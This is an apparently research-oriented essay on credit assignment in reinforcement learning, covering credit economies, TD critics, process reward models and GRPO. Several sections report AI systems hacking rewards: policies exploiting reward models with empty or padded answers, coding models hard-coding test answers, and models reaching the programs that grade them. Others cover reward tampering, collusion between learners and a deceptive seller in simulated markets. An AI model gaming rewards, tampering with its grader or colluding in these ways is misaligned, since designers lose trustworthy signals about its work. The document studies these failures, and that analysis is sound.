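On new Minecraft worlds, the three agents earned 41.5 on average, compared with 20.3 for a single agent trained with the same amount of computing. They also did better at robot navigation, and when answering questions from a collection of documents they got 21 percent right, compared with 9 percent for the single agent.

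One of Xu and colleagues' ablations nearly separates the effect of honest prices from the effect of conservation. They kept the auction but replaced the bids with random numbers when dividing up the reward. Credit was still conserved, because the derivation above works for any shares. The average reward at the same point in training fell from about 42 to 31. It was about 15 when the agents took turns and received no shares. Random shares also make the training signal noisier, which could account for part of the drop, but the result fits the Chain experiment, where the agents learned very little from balanced payments at the wrong prices.

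### Agents that set out to cheat

The agents in all these experiments may bid badly, but they do not collude. Duplicate agents offer no protection against collusion. If the two right-moving agents in the Chain environment agree that only one of them will bid, the state next to the goal has a single serious buyer, and its price falls to nearly zero. The pair can then share the 0.8, while the agents earlier in the chain receive almost nothing. Every payment still balances, as it did when there was only one right-moving agent.

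Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. Qi and colleagues analyze them theoretically. They prove that an agent goes bankrupt if it always bids more than it can expect to receive. In a cooperating group, payments between members cancel, so the group survives if it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out. That income can come from external reward or from other agents that overpay, so the proof doesn't rule out a group of parasites. Their closest experiment tested whether an agent with access to every tool would take over when added to the market for financial questions. The agent multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, but it had no instructions to exploit the others.

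According to Gemp and colleagues, *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of market, in which agents compete to carry out a task for the lowest payment and the winner can subcontract parts of it. A single model estimates the work's value, and the agents estimate only their own costs. This removes the resale prices that can form a bubble, but an agent could still gain by overstating its costs if its rivals did the same.

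*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) does include deliberate deception, though in simulated markets for goods and not in a learning system's internal accounts. In one market, twelve language-model sellers offer used cars to twelve language-model buyers. A single deceiver runs several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as good ones. When buyers' ratings push one seller's reputation below 0.3, the deceiver abandons that identity and opens a new one with a starting reputation of 0.8.

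The deceiver took less than 5 percent of all revenue with three false sellers and, depending on the buyers' model, 10 to 17 percent with nine. In a market with six false sellers, telling buyers to check prices and reputations for consistency cut its share by about 30 percent. The sales were ordinary transfers from buyer to seller, but the deceiver exploited the free reputation that came with each new identity, much as a seller in Economy of Minds could live on newcomers' endowments.

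Another of Karten and colleagues' markets shows that whether competition helps depends on which side of a trade it is on. Five firms sold the same product, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they could see. With two of the three models tested, most firms undercut one another until they went bankrupt. When customers could compare all five firms, more than 65 percent of the firms failed with every model, even when all of them were instructed to keep prices above cost. The duplicates in a credit economy compete as buyers, which pushes prices up towards what a state is worth. Competition between sellers pushes prices down, and nothing in these markets stopped them from falling below the cost of production.

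## What carries over to agents with learned critics?

Most reinforcement learning agents have no internal market in which rules bid and go bankrupt, but many have a critic that estimates future reward. The number used to train the critic has the same form as a rule's profit, so some results about credit economies apply to it exactly, while others apply only by analogy.

### The critic's error and the rule's profit

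Suppose the critic estimates the value of state s as V(s). The agent acts, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If prices replace the estimates, this error is the profit of a rule that buys the right to act in s and resells it in s′. A positive error means the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises V(s) by a fraction of the error, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

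Sutton (1988) named this family of methods and gave it its first theory in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. One of his examples is a forecaster who on Monday gives a 50 percent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday gives 75 percent. The forecaster can raise the forecast for days like Monday immediately, without waiting for Saturday. Sutton lists Holland's bucket brigade among the earlier methods that work this way, since each rule's strength moves towards the strength of the rule that acts next.

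A critic can reproduce the earlier chain of three rules, which led to a payoff of 50. The critic passes through three states in a row, with starting estimates of 100, a learning rate of 0.1, no discount and a final reward of 500, a tenth of which (50) is added to the last estimate. After three runs, its estimates are 100.4, 111.2 and 208.4, exactly the strengths of the three rules. Each update removes a tenth of an estimate and adds a tenth of the next one, which then loses that same tenth in its own update. A critic therefore conserves credit, without being designed to, if it keeps a separate estimate for every state and learns once from each step of a complete episode.

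Sutton also notes that Holland's bucket brigade pays the rules that caused others to act, whereas TD methods give credit according to what came just before. In a neural network, backpropagation separately works out which connections to change. The bucket brigade was meant to solve both the temporal and the structural credit assignment problems with one payment.

Later researchers made the link more precise. Marco Dorigo and Hugues Bersini showed in 1994 that a very simple classifier system learns just as Q-learning does, provided that its rules don't generalise and that it never creates or deletes any, according to *Convergence and Generalization in Learning Classifier Systems* (Wada, Takadama and colleagues, 2004). That paper extends the equivalence to ZCS with general rules, but again only while the population of rules stays fixed. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull,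 2014) likewise writes ZCS's payments as a TD update on the total strength of the acting group. These results don't cover the genetic algorithm, which caused much of the trouble with parasitic and overgeneral rules.

Competition doesn't carry over either. Chang and colleagues note that Sutton's convergence proof doesn't cover parts that compete with one another, and they meant their own theory of auctions to fill that gap. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) describe a general Hayek-type market and argue that at equilibrium each agent has an incentive to bid the value function. They also prove that a market can carry out the same computation as a given neural network when the only agents with any wealth are those that match the network's layers.

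That proof covers what the network computes, not how it learns. The market learns through payments between agents, whereas an ordinary network adjusts all its connections to serve one shared objective. A useless neuron has no balance of its own, so calling it a parasite is only a loose analogy.

### An overrated state pays back what it gave

When we add up the discounted TD errors, the estimates for the states in between cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping. If δ₀ is the error on the first step, then after n steps

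δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ₋₁ = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ) + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀).

If the episode really ends at sₙ, no more reward can follow, so V(sₙ) is 0. The errors then add up to the return minus the first estimate, however wrong the critic is about the states in between.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a reward of 10 at the end of its route and rewards aren't discounted. Every state along the way has a true value of 10, but the critic estimates the doorway's value at 20.

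| Move | Reward | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the doorway | 0 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| On to the address | 0 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Drop-off | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 10 when it enters the doorway and loses 10 when it leaves. With a discount of 0.9, it gains only 9 for entering, but the loss comes one step later, so it also counts as 9.

Whether this protects the agent depends on which errors count towards which action. In the simplest design, only an action's own error counts towards it. The move into the doorway then gets +10, and the robot learns to prefer that route to an equally good one. The credit economy had the same problem, because the rule that sold a dead end kept its profit and the buyer took the loss. In the robot's case, the loss doesn't correct the choice of route because it counts towards whatever the robot does in the doorway.

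If each action instead gets credit for all the errors that follow it, the two entries cancel and the doorway no longer attracts the agent. But the action's credit then also includes all the good and bad luck in the rest of the episode. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a common compromise, discounts later errors by an additional factor λ for each step. The move into the doorway then keeps a credit of 10 × (1 − λ), or 0.5 when λ is 0.95.

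The critic also learns from each exit. With a learning rate of 0.1, every exit removes a tenth of the remaining overestimate, which falls below 1 after 22 visits. Unlike the seller in a market, a working critic soon corrects the false value.

### How the second entry goes missing

All of this relies on the agent recording both entries and giving them the same weight, which agents often don't do. The following cases come from the algebra and don't show how often the problem occurs.

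Agents commonly collect experience in pieces of fixed length. When a piece stops before the episode ends, the program substitutes the critic's estimate of the last state's value for the rewards after the cut, which is called bootstrapping. If the cut falls when the robot is in the doorway, the errors include the +10 but not the −10. The leftover term γⁿV(sₙ) corresponds to the resale price in a bubble. If the robot continues from the doorway, the −10 comes in the next piece, too late to count against the move into the doorway, and if the program resets the robot, the −10 never occurs.

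Without a discount, waiting in the doorway carries no penalty, because the estimate is the same before and after each step. A robot that could stall until its time ran out would therefore collect an unearned 10 on every run. Setting the last estimate to 0 doesn't work in general, because a robot that was about to deliver its parcel when time ran out would get an error of −10 for an interruption it didn't cause. So the program has to distinguish between a task that has ended and a recording that has stopped.

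The critic can also change between the robot's entering a state and leaving it. Suppose the robot gains 10 on entering, and the critic then learns from other experience and reduces its overestimate to 4. The robot loses only 4 on leaving and keeps 6. Sutton recommended calculating both estimates in an error with the same version of the critic, so that a change in the critic doesn't look like a change in the situation. He noted that Holland's bucket brigade doesn't do this. Even then, two successive errors can contain different estimates for the state they share.

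Clipping, which limits extreme numbers to keep training stable, can create a net gain from a loop whose gains and losses would otherwise cancel. Suppose the estimates rise by 1 on each of ten steps, then fall by 10 on the eleventh as the agent returns to its starting point. If the program limits errors to between −5 and 5, the rises still add up to 10 but the fall counts as only 5, so the agent gains 5 on every lap without earning any reward.

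PPO, which also trained some of the bidding agents, instead limits how far an action's probability can move in one round of training, commonly to 20 percent. If the probability of leaving the doorway has already fallen by 25 percent, its error of −10 has no further effect, but the +10 for entering still has an effect if that action's probability has risen by only 10 percent.

Rescaling has a similar effect. Many programs divide the errors by their standard deviation within each batch of experience. If the entry falls in a batch with a standard deviation of 5 and the exit in one with 20, they count as +2 and −0.5.

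### Estimates that rise with no debit

A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the value of every state, so raising one estimate usually raises others too. Suppose a critic has a single adjustable number w and values one state at w and the next at 2w. There is no reward anywhere, so both values should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error on the move from the first state to the second is 0.99 × 2w − w, or 0.98w. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update on that move increases w by 9.8 percent. If w starts at 10, it passes 100 after 25 updates.

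The matching debit comes from the next move, from the second state to the end, which reduces w by 40 percent. An agent that learns equally from both moves soon brings w close to 0. But many agents store their experience and learn from random samples of it, and some never see the second move because the recording stops before it. The estimates can then grow without limit even though every reward is zero. Under the accounting identity for credit economies, this growth would count as created credit.

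Wada and colleagues worried about this kind of growth in ZCS, because Leemon Baird had constructed examples in which Q-learning with similar estimates diverged. They adopted Baird's remedy, the residual gradient method, which adjusts both sides of the error. In a critic with separate estimates and no discount, this method raises the first state's estimate and lowers the next state's by the same amount. Applied to w, it shrinks w by 9.6 percent per update instead of increasing it. Wada and colleagues show that this version of ZCS converges if its set of rules stays fixed and its learning rate decreases appropriately.

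So a critic can have an explicit debit, but the debit applies regardless of which estimate is wrong. If the second state is correctly estimated at 10 and the first is wrongly estimated at 0, the method raises the first estimate but also lowers the second.

Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959, the oldest TD program, moved its evaluation of each position towards that of the next one, but didn't adjust its evaluation of the last position to match the result of the game. Samuel realised that a function that gave every position the same value would satisfy this rule perfectly, so he added a fixed term for the difference in pieces, although the adjustable terms could still cancel it.

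Samuel found that the program sometimes got worse during long play against itself, and that it improved again after he set its largest weight back to zero. He thought this freed the program from a local optimum. Sutton suggests the reset may instead have freed it from evaluations that were consistent with one another but had little to do with winning. Nobody tested which explanation was right, and the program learned to play well despite the missing constraint.

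### Paying at the highest estimate

Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. After an action it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a) in the next state.

In market terms, the earlier action receives the highest bid for the next state, whichever action is taken there, as in Cliff and Ross's version of ZCS. Wilson had described both payment rules in 1994, according to Wada and colleagues. Using the highest bid works well if the estimates are accurate, but if they are noisy, the highest one is likely to be too high.

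Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each truly worth 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions it would average 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.5. This excess accumulates over successive choices, so without discounting, ten in a row would make the first state look worth about 15, even though there is no reward.

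Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated the most. But in a bucket brigade, a winner that overestimated loses strength. In Q-learning, an overestimate raises the earlier estimate at once, and is corrected only when the agent tries the action and observes the result. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't try the action.

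Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates based on separate experience. One set is used to pick the action and the other to estimate its value. In the example with ten worthless actions, the second estimate averages 0 because its noise did not affect the choice. When the actions differ in value, the first set sometimes picks a worse one, so the method can underestimate the highest action value.

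Pessimistic critics are designed to underestimate value. In 2018, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues introduced an agent that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. If a single worthless action has two independent estimates of the same quality as before, the lower one averages −0.56. Underestimating is usually safer than overestimating, because an agent seeks out actions it overrates and avoids those it underrates. But the agent may never discover that an action it avoids was good.

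### Adding up scores for steps

Language models that solve mathematics problems write out their reasoning in steps, and a check on the final answer gives one score for the whole text. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step. This could solve the credit assignment problem, but it also lets the first model, the policy, collect reward before it reaches an answer.

Suppose a PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, and the estimate stays at 0.8 throughout. If the program adds up the scores, an answer in three steps gets 2.4 and the same answer in six steps gets 4.8. This happens because each step gets the full value of the position it reaches, without subtracting the value of the position it started from. If each step got only the change in the estimate, as with a TD error, both answers would get the same total, 0.8 minus the estimate before the first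 step.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model (PRM) on human judgements of individual steps and used it to train three Qwen models. They compared the usual rule, which credits each step with the sum of later scores, with one that bases each step's credit on the lowest score. In one example from training, the first three steps of an answer describe a plan and the other six carry it out.

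| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum makes all the planning steps more likely and all the working steps less likely, including two that the PRM rated highly. A model trained this way can learn to plan without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. The minimum makes every step less likely, most of all the fifth, which has the first negative score.

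With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum, the best saved version scored 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

This effect was measured in a modern system and is consistent with the arithmetic of the missing debit. It doesn't prove that the missing debit was the cause, because using the minimum also keeps the credit within a narrower range. Rewarding each step by the change in its score would have tested this more directly.

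### Shorter and shorter answers

Taking the minimum isn't a conservation rule either. A further step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a model can't gain by adding steps but can gain by leaving them out.

Cheng and colleagues' model with the minimum started to hack the PRM at around step 270, when its PRM scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. It did this with irrelevant remarks such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with empty answers. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these openings high scores. Much as with the recording that stops in the doorway, the policy collects the estimate at a promising position, and no later step cancels it.

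A different mistake taught the policy to put its whole answer into one step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to judge. To compare each answer with the average, one version of the program subtracted the average score per step from every step. If that average is 0.2, a five-step answer loses 1 and a one-step answer loses only 0.2, so when two answers have the same total credit, the one with fewer steps scores higher.

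*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same two kinds of failure. It compares an ordinary PRM with one trained without human labels for the steps. Policies learned to exploit both PRMs, either by giving empty or nonsensical answers or by stopping after a single step. With the unsupervised PRM, the hacking began substantially later and the policy stayed closer to the original model.

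These cases may not count as internal reward hacking. When a fixed PRM is the only source of reward, its score is the external reward, and a policy that exploits it is hacking externally. Cheng and colleagues' mixed version comes closer to the internal kind, because a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for the correct answer and the PRM's scores mainly served to guide the steps. This version also collapsed at step 25 with the sum, but with the minimum it trained stably and reached 53.3 percent, the best result of all. A few real rewards therefore helped a good deal, but only when the credit for the steps was not already pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

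### When the final estimate is the reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, come closest here to showing a policy that exploits a critic. One of the PRMs they tested, Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, so it is effectively a value function. They used its score for the last step as the reward, so adding steps did not automatically raise the reward. For a second PRM, from the Qwen family, they used the minimum step score.

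Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as its only reward. The scores rose above 0.9, which is nearly perfect, while fewer than 4 percent of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute about 43 percent of the gain in score to style. The model was small and the problems were hard, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that training destroyed an ability.

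Policies trained with the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate but faulty arguments. Those trained with the Qwen PRM wrote very little, which left hardly anything to mark as wrong, as one would expect when the reward is the minimum step score. The Skywork result shows that cancelling the intermediate estimates is not enough. If the reward for each step is the change in score, the total is the last score minus the first, and the policy had learned to inflate the last score. In an episode with a real reward, the actual result replaces the final estimate, but here the final score still came from the PRM.

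Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the PRMs directly, by searching for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35 at best, and the Qwen model's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this resistance to using the minimum step score, because raising one step's score tends to lower another's. But a policy that could rewrite the whole answer still exploited the Qwen PRM.

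A frozen PRM is easier to exploit than a working critic, which keeps learning from real rewards and so corrects some of its mistakes. These experiments therefore don't measure how often agents exploit an ordinary critic during training. Learned scores can also work well. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that writes out its reasons before judging each step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the PRM's final verdicts averaged 47.4 percent across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for one trained on whether its answers were correct.

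Rahman and colleagues also had to deal with policies that exploited the PRM. Among other precautions, they gave no reward to an answer that contained more than one final result or continued after giving it. One of the reward formulas they tried shows how hard it is to remove the incentive to pad. It bases 40 percent of the reward on the share of steps that the PRM marks as correct. If three of four steps are correct, that part of the reward is 0.30. Adding six trivial but correct steps would raise it to 0.36 without fixing the incorrect step.

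### Training without a critic

Many language models now learn without a critic. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the program compares them with one another. The credit for each answer is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Rahman and colleagues used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a credit of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The credits in a group always add to zero, so this method also conserves credit, but across competing answers rather than successive steps.

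GRPO in this form avoids most of the failures described above because it doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states. It can't overrate a doorway, and it doesn't take a maximum over noisy estimates. But it loses the detailed credit that a critic was supposed to provide. It gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame, so it rewards mistaken steps in a correct answer and penalizes good steps that came before an error. The program also has to generate many complete answers from the same starting point, which is easy for a mathematics problem but difficult for a robot or a task that takes days.

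Rahman and colleagues tried to recover some of the detail by combining GRPO with a PRM. In one version, a correct step in a failed answer gets no penalty and an incorrect step in a successful answer gets no credit. This makes the credit fairer, but the credits in a group no longer have to sum to zero, and training again rewards the policy for scoring well with the PRM at every step.

Cheng and colleagues found that training with PRM scores needed about 30 percent as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on final answers alone. They also compared GAE, which needs a critic, with GRPO and two other methods that don't, all using PRM scores and some correct answers. All four performed similarly for the first 150 steps. GAE learned a little more slowly and was slightly more stable towards the end, but its calculations took about 30 percent longer. The critic seems to have made little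 difference to learning on tasks this short.

Removing the critic also doesn't correct a faulty reward. Suppose a PRM gives a high score to empty answers. The first empty answer in a group of 16 gets a large positive credit, so the policy produces more of them. Once all 16 are empty and score the same, each reward equals the group average. Every credit is then zero, so the comparison produces no update back toward non-empty answers.

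## What can still be exploited when the internal accounts balance?

A credit economy with perfect accounts would also fail to correct a PRM that gives empty answers a high score. The agent that submits them would earn the most, outbid its rivals and pay whichever agents helped keep the answer empty. Conservation governs only transfers between the parts of a system, so it holds whether or not the designer intended the reward.

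### Sound accounts and a faulty reward

*X-Coder* (2026) documents external reward hacking by a language model trained on programming-contest problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests its program passed. The researchers read 700 of the trained model's programs, four for each of 175 problems, and found hacks in 60 of them (8.6 percent). In 56, the model had written memorised sample answers into the code instead of computing them, and the other four printed a constant or a similar guess. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the remaining one also contained a correct algorithm.

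The hacks therefore added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score, but such hacks can still earn reward in training, because this kind of reward gives partial credit. Suppose a problem has ten tests, two of which use the samples printed in the problem. A program that just prints those two answers earns 0.2, while a real attempt with a bug that makes it fail every test earns nothing. The count of hacks covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show how much of the hacking came from training.

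In a credit economy, agents would pass the 0.2 backwards like any other reward. The agent that writes the reciting program could pay up to 0.2 to an agent that had copied the sample answers out of the problem, but would pay nothing to one that had analysed the problem properly. The better the economy assigned credit, the sooner it would develop a chain of agents that work together to recite answers.

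Reward hacking seems to be more common when the task is unclear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents hard-coded test answers on at most 2.1 percent of unambiguous problems, but on 22 to 44 percent of ambiguous ones. The percentages for ambiguous problems are all multiples of a ninth, so they probably come from only nine problems.

### Changing the reward or the balances

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer wants, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The observed reward comes from an implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into a number. Reward tampering means interfering with this process, either by changing the function itself or by feeding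 it misleading information. Reciting sample answers does neither, because the tests work as designed.

Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The observed reward is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants a = 1 for diamonds and b = −1 for rocks. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, but the agent can correct them by visiting the user's square. Two other squares switch a and b between −1 and 1 whenever the agent steps on those squares. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, although the intended reward is 0.

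Baum's three conditions don't prevent this. Suppose the delivery robot normally earns 10 per parcel, and a new agent finds an action that makes the reward program pay 100. The agent buys the world for 10, takes that action and sells the world for nearly 100, because the next agent will collect 100. The economy has correctly credited the extra reward to the agent that caused it. Every trade is voluntary, every payment balances, and the new agent has increased what the system receives.

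The balances are also numbers in a computer's memory, and the payment rules only ensure that payments conserve credit. An agent that adds 500 directly to its own balance has made no payment, so it hasn't broken a payment rule. An audit could catch this by checking the total. If the balances add up to 1,000 and a reward of 10 arrives, the new total should be 1,010, so a total of 1,510 reveals the forgery.

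The same audit misses two other changes. If the agent takes the 500 from another account, as PSALM3 allowed, the total is still 1,010. If it changes the recorded reward from 10 to 510, the expected and actual totals are both 1,510. Preventing these changes requires access control, such as the protected code that Lenat added to Eurisko. Some language models gain access to the programs that grade them, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made such exploits more common.

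Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold against ever more capable agents, so they look for designs that give an agent no incentive to tamper. In one design, the agent predicts the results of its plans and scores them with its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. Setting both numbers to 1 then gains the agent nothing, because it still scores the predicted rocks with the current function.

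If the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function would govern all its future choices, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that the second kind of agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions and that the reward for a state depends only on that state.

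An agent rewarded for diamonds could feed its reward function misleading information by, in effect, taping pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image, since an agent that predicts well has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

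These designs are hard to carry over to a credit economy, which selects agents by the reward that has reached their accounts. An agent that happens on a way to tamper with its reward gains credit without having planned to. The program could instead pay agents according to a protected copy of the original reward function. Agents would then gain nothing by changing the function, but they could still profit by feeding it misleading inputs, and the copy would keep any faults in the original.

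### When is it worth keeping the world?

According to Baum and Durdanovic, an owner in the Hayek machine has the right to refuse a sale by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. But this right also lets an owner keep control when another agent would do better.

An owner gains little from this in Blocks World. Only a finished stack earns the reward, and the problem ends after a fixed number of moves, about 3,170 for 200 blocks in three colours. An owner that can't finish the stack and refuses to sell loses what it paid for the world.

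In a task with a steady income, by contrast, a better agent can be shut out because it has too little money. Suppose the owner earns 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so keeping the world forever is worth 100. A rival would earn 2 per step, which makes the world worth 200 to it. If the rival can afford to bid 150, both gain from a sale at that price. If it has only 60, the owner does better to refuse any bid it can make, and the system earns 1 per step instead of 2.

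Keeping the world can also simply be a mistake. A Hayek agent can't adjust its bid to its rivals, so an owner with a wealth of 1,000 might always bid 250 and turn down the offer of 150. The error never reduces its wealth, because each winning bid returns to its own account.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current owner a small, fixed fraction of its wealth per step as rent. At 1 percent, an idle owner with 1,000 would have less than 60 after 280 steps and could no longer outbid the poor rival, which has 60. An owner that earns 1 per step is harder to remove, because its wealth levels off at 100, where the rent equals its income. It would lose to a bid of 150 after 288 steps, but the rival with 60 could never outbid it. Rent therefore removes owners that rely on past profits, but it doesn't help a good agent that can't raise enough money to outbid the owner.

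### Bets with limited losses

Two theories give precise reasons for making every bettor risk a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Simple programs called traders buy and sell these shares at each day's prices while a separate process gradually publishes proved statements.

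A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Its possible losses stop growing once the proof appears, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day.

The main theorem guarantees that for any computable process of publishing proofs, there is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if it can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, for a statement such as "my price today is below 50 cents", a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell otherwise, so it would trade at every price.

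Limited budgets are essential to the construction. The algorithm admits trader number k on day k, in an endless series of copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's trades so that the copy can't lose more than its budget, and permanently stops the copy from trading once the trader's losses could have reached that amount. If a trader's worst loss is $7.50, the algorithm stops some of its copies, but those with budgets of $8 or more keep trading.

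The algorithm then multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them all together. The most that all the copies can lose is

(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2.

Each day, the algorithm chooses prices at which the combined trades can gain almost nothing, and over all time they gain at most $1. No copy's gains can grow without limit, because the other copies' losses of at most $2 couldn't offset them, and the combined gain would pass $1.

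The guarantee does allow large gains. The inequality in the proof implies a limit of 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars for each copy before the scaling, which is $6,144 for the tenth trader with a budget of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for theories able to describe computations, no program can calculate how long the prices will take to become accurate. They don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

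### Promises backed by wealth

Logical inductors only form beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward for choosing it.

A learner is rational in this sense if it meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the learner estimates, the learner must keep testing what the hypothesis recommends. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

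Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements for any sequence of decisions if the hypotheses are computable and a program can list them all. If the hypotheses' running times share a bound on how fast they grow, the learner needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses do. If an efficient hypothesis can identify an option in each round and calculate a reward which that option guarantees, a learner that meets both requirements will eventually earn an average reward at least as high as the average guarantee.

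The algorithm is an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid, and the learner takes the action it recommends and credits it with the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. One suggested formula gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n.

Suppose a reliable hypothesis already has enough credit to promise 0.5 in every round, and always delivers what it promises. The first hypothesis on the list promises 1 and delivers nothing, and it must spend at least 0.5 each time it wins. Its allowances total just under 7.5 over the first 1,000 rounds, so it can win at most 14 of them. Over a million rounds they total about 14.4, enough for 28 wins.

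This is a strong argument for finite budgets. Baum only conjectured that an economy of ignorant agents would improve in a reasonable time, whereas this theorem holds however bad most of the hypotheses are. But the auction is much simpler than a credit economy. The winner's bid disappears instead of going to another hypothesis, so there are no suppliers, no resale and no long chain in which credit could be misassigned.

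The learner also aims only for the best reward in the current round, regardless of later rounds. A budget limits how often a bad hypothesis wins but not how much damage each win does, so one of its 14 wins would be enough if it let the hypothesis rewrite the reward program.

### Two learners that keep prices low

Learners that meet this standard of rationality can also collude. Suppose two learners can each bid 0 or 0.4 for a state worth 1 to either of them, and equal bids give each an even chance of winning. If both bid 0, each gains 0.5 on average. If only one bids 0.4, it gains 0.6 and the other gets nothing. If both bid 0.4, each gains 0.3 on average. In a single round, each learner does better by bidding 0.4 whatever the other bids, so the seller receives 0.4.

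Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their learners can still settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each learner more than it could secure alone. In this example, each could secure 0.3 alone. Both learners bidding 0 is one such pattern, and the seller then receives nothing.

The two learners built for the proof follow the agreed pattern almost all the time. Occasionally one tests the advice to bid 0.4, and the other bids 0.4 in the same round. The test then earns only 0.3, so the learner has evidence that the higher bid earns less than promised. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that separately designed learners would arrive at this arrangement. Each learner also contains a whole auction of its own, so the result applies to a credit economy only if its bidders are themselves sophisticated learners.

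### Money for untested bettors

A new agent has earned nothing, so it can't bid more than zero unless it is given money. In the Hayek machine, the agent's parent provided this money. The starting sum was zero until an agent earned the first reward, so the earliest agents could create offspring without any money. New agents often made the system fail at problems it could already solve, so Baum and Durdanovic measured its progress only on problems during which no new agent appeared.

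Logical induction in effect sets aside a fixed fund of $2. The copies of the first trader can lose at most $1 in total, those of the second 50 cents, and those of the tenth about a fifth of a cent. A fixed fund can therefore pay for an endless series of new traders, but each starts with half as much as the one before and gains influence mainly by winning bets.

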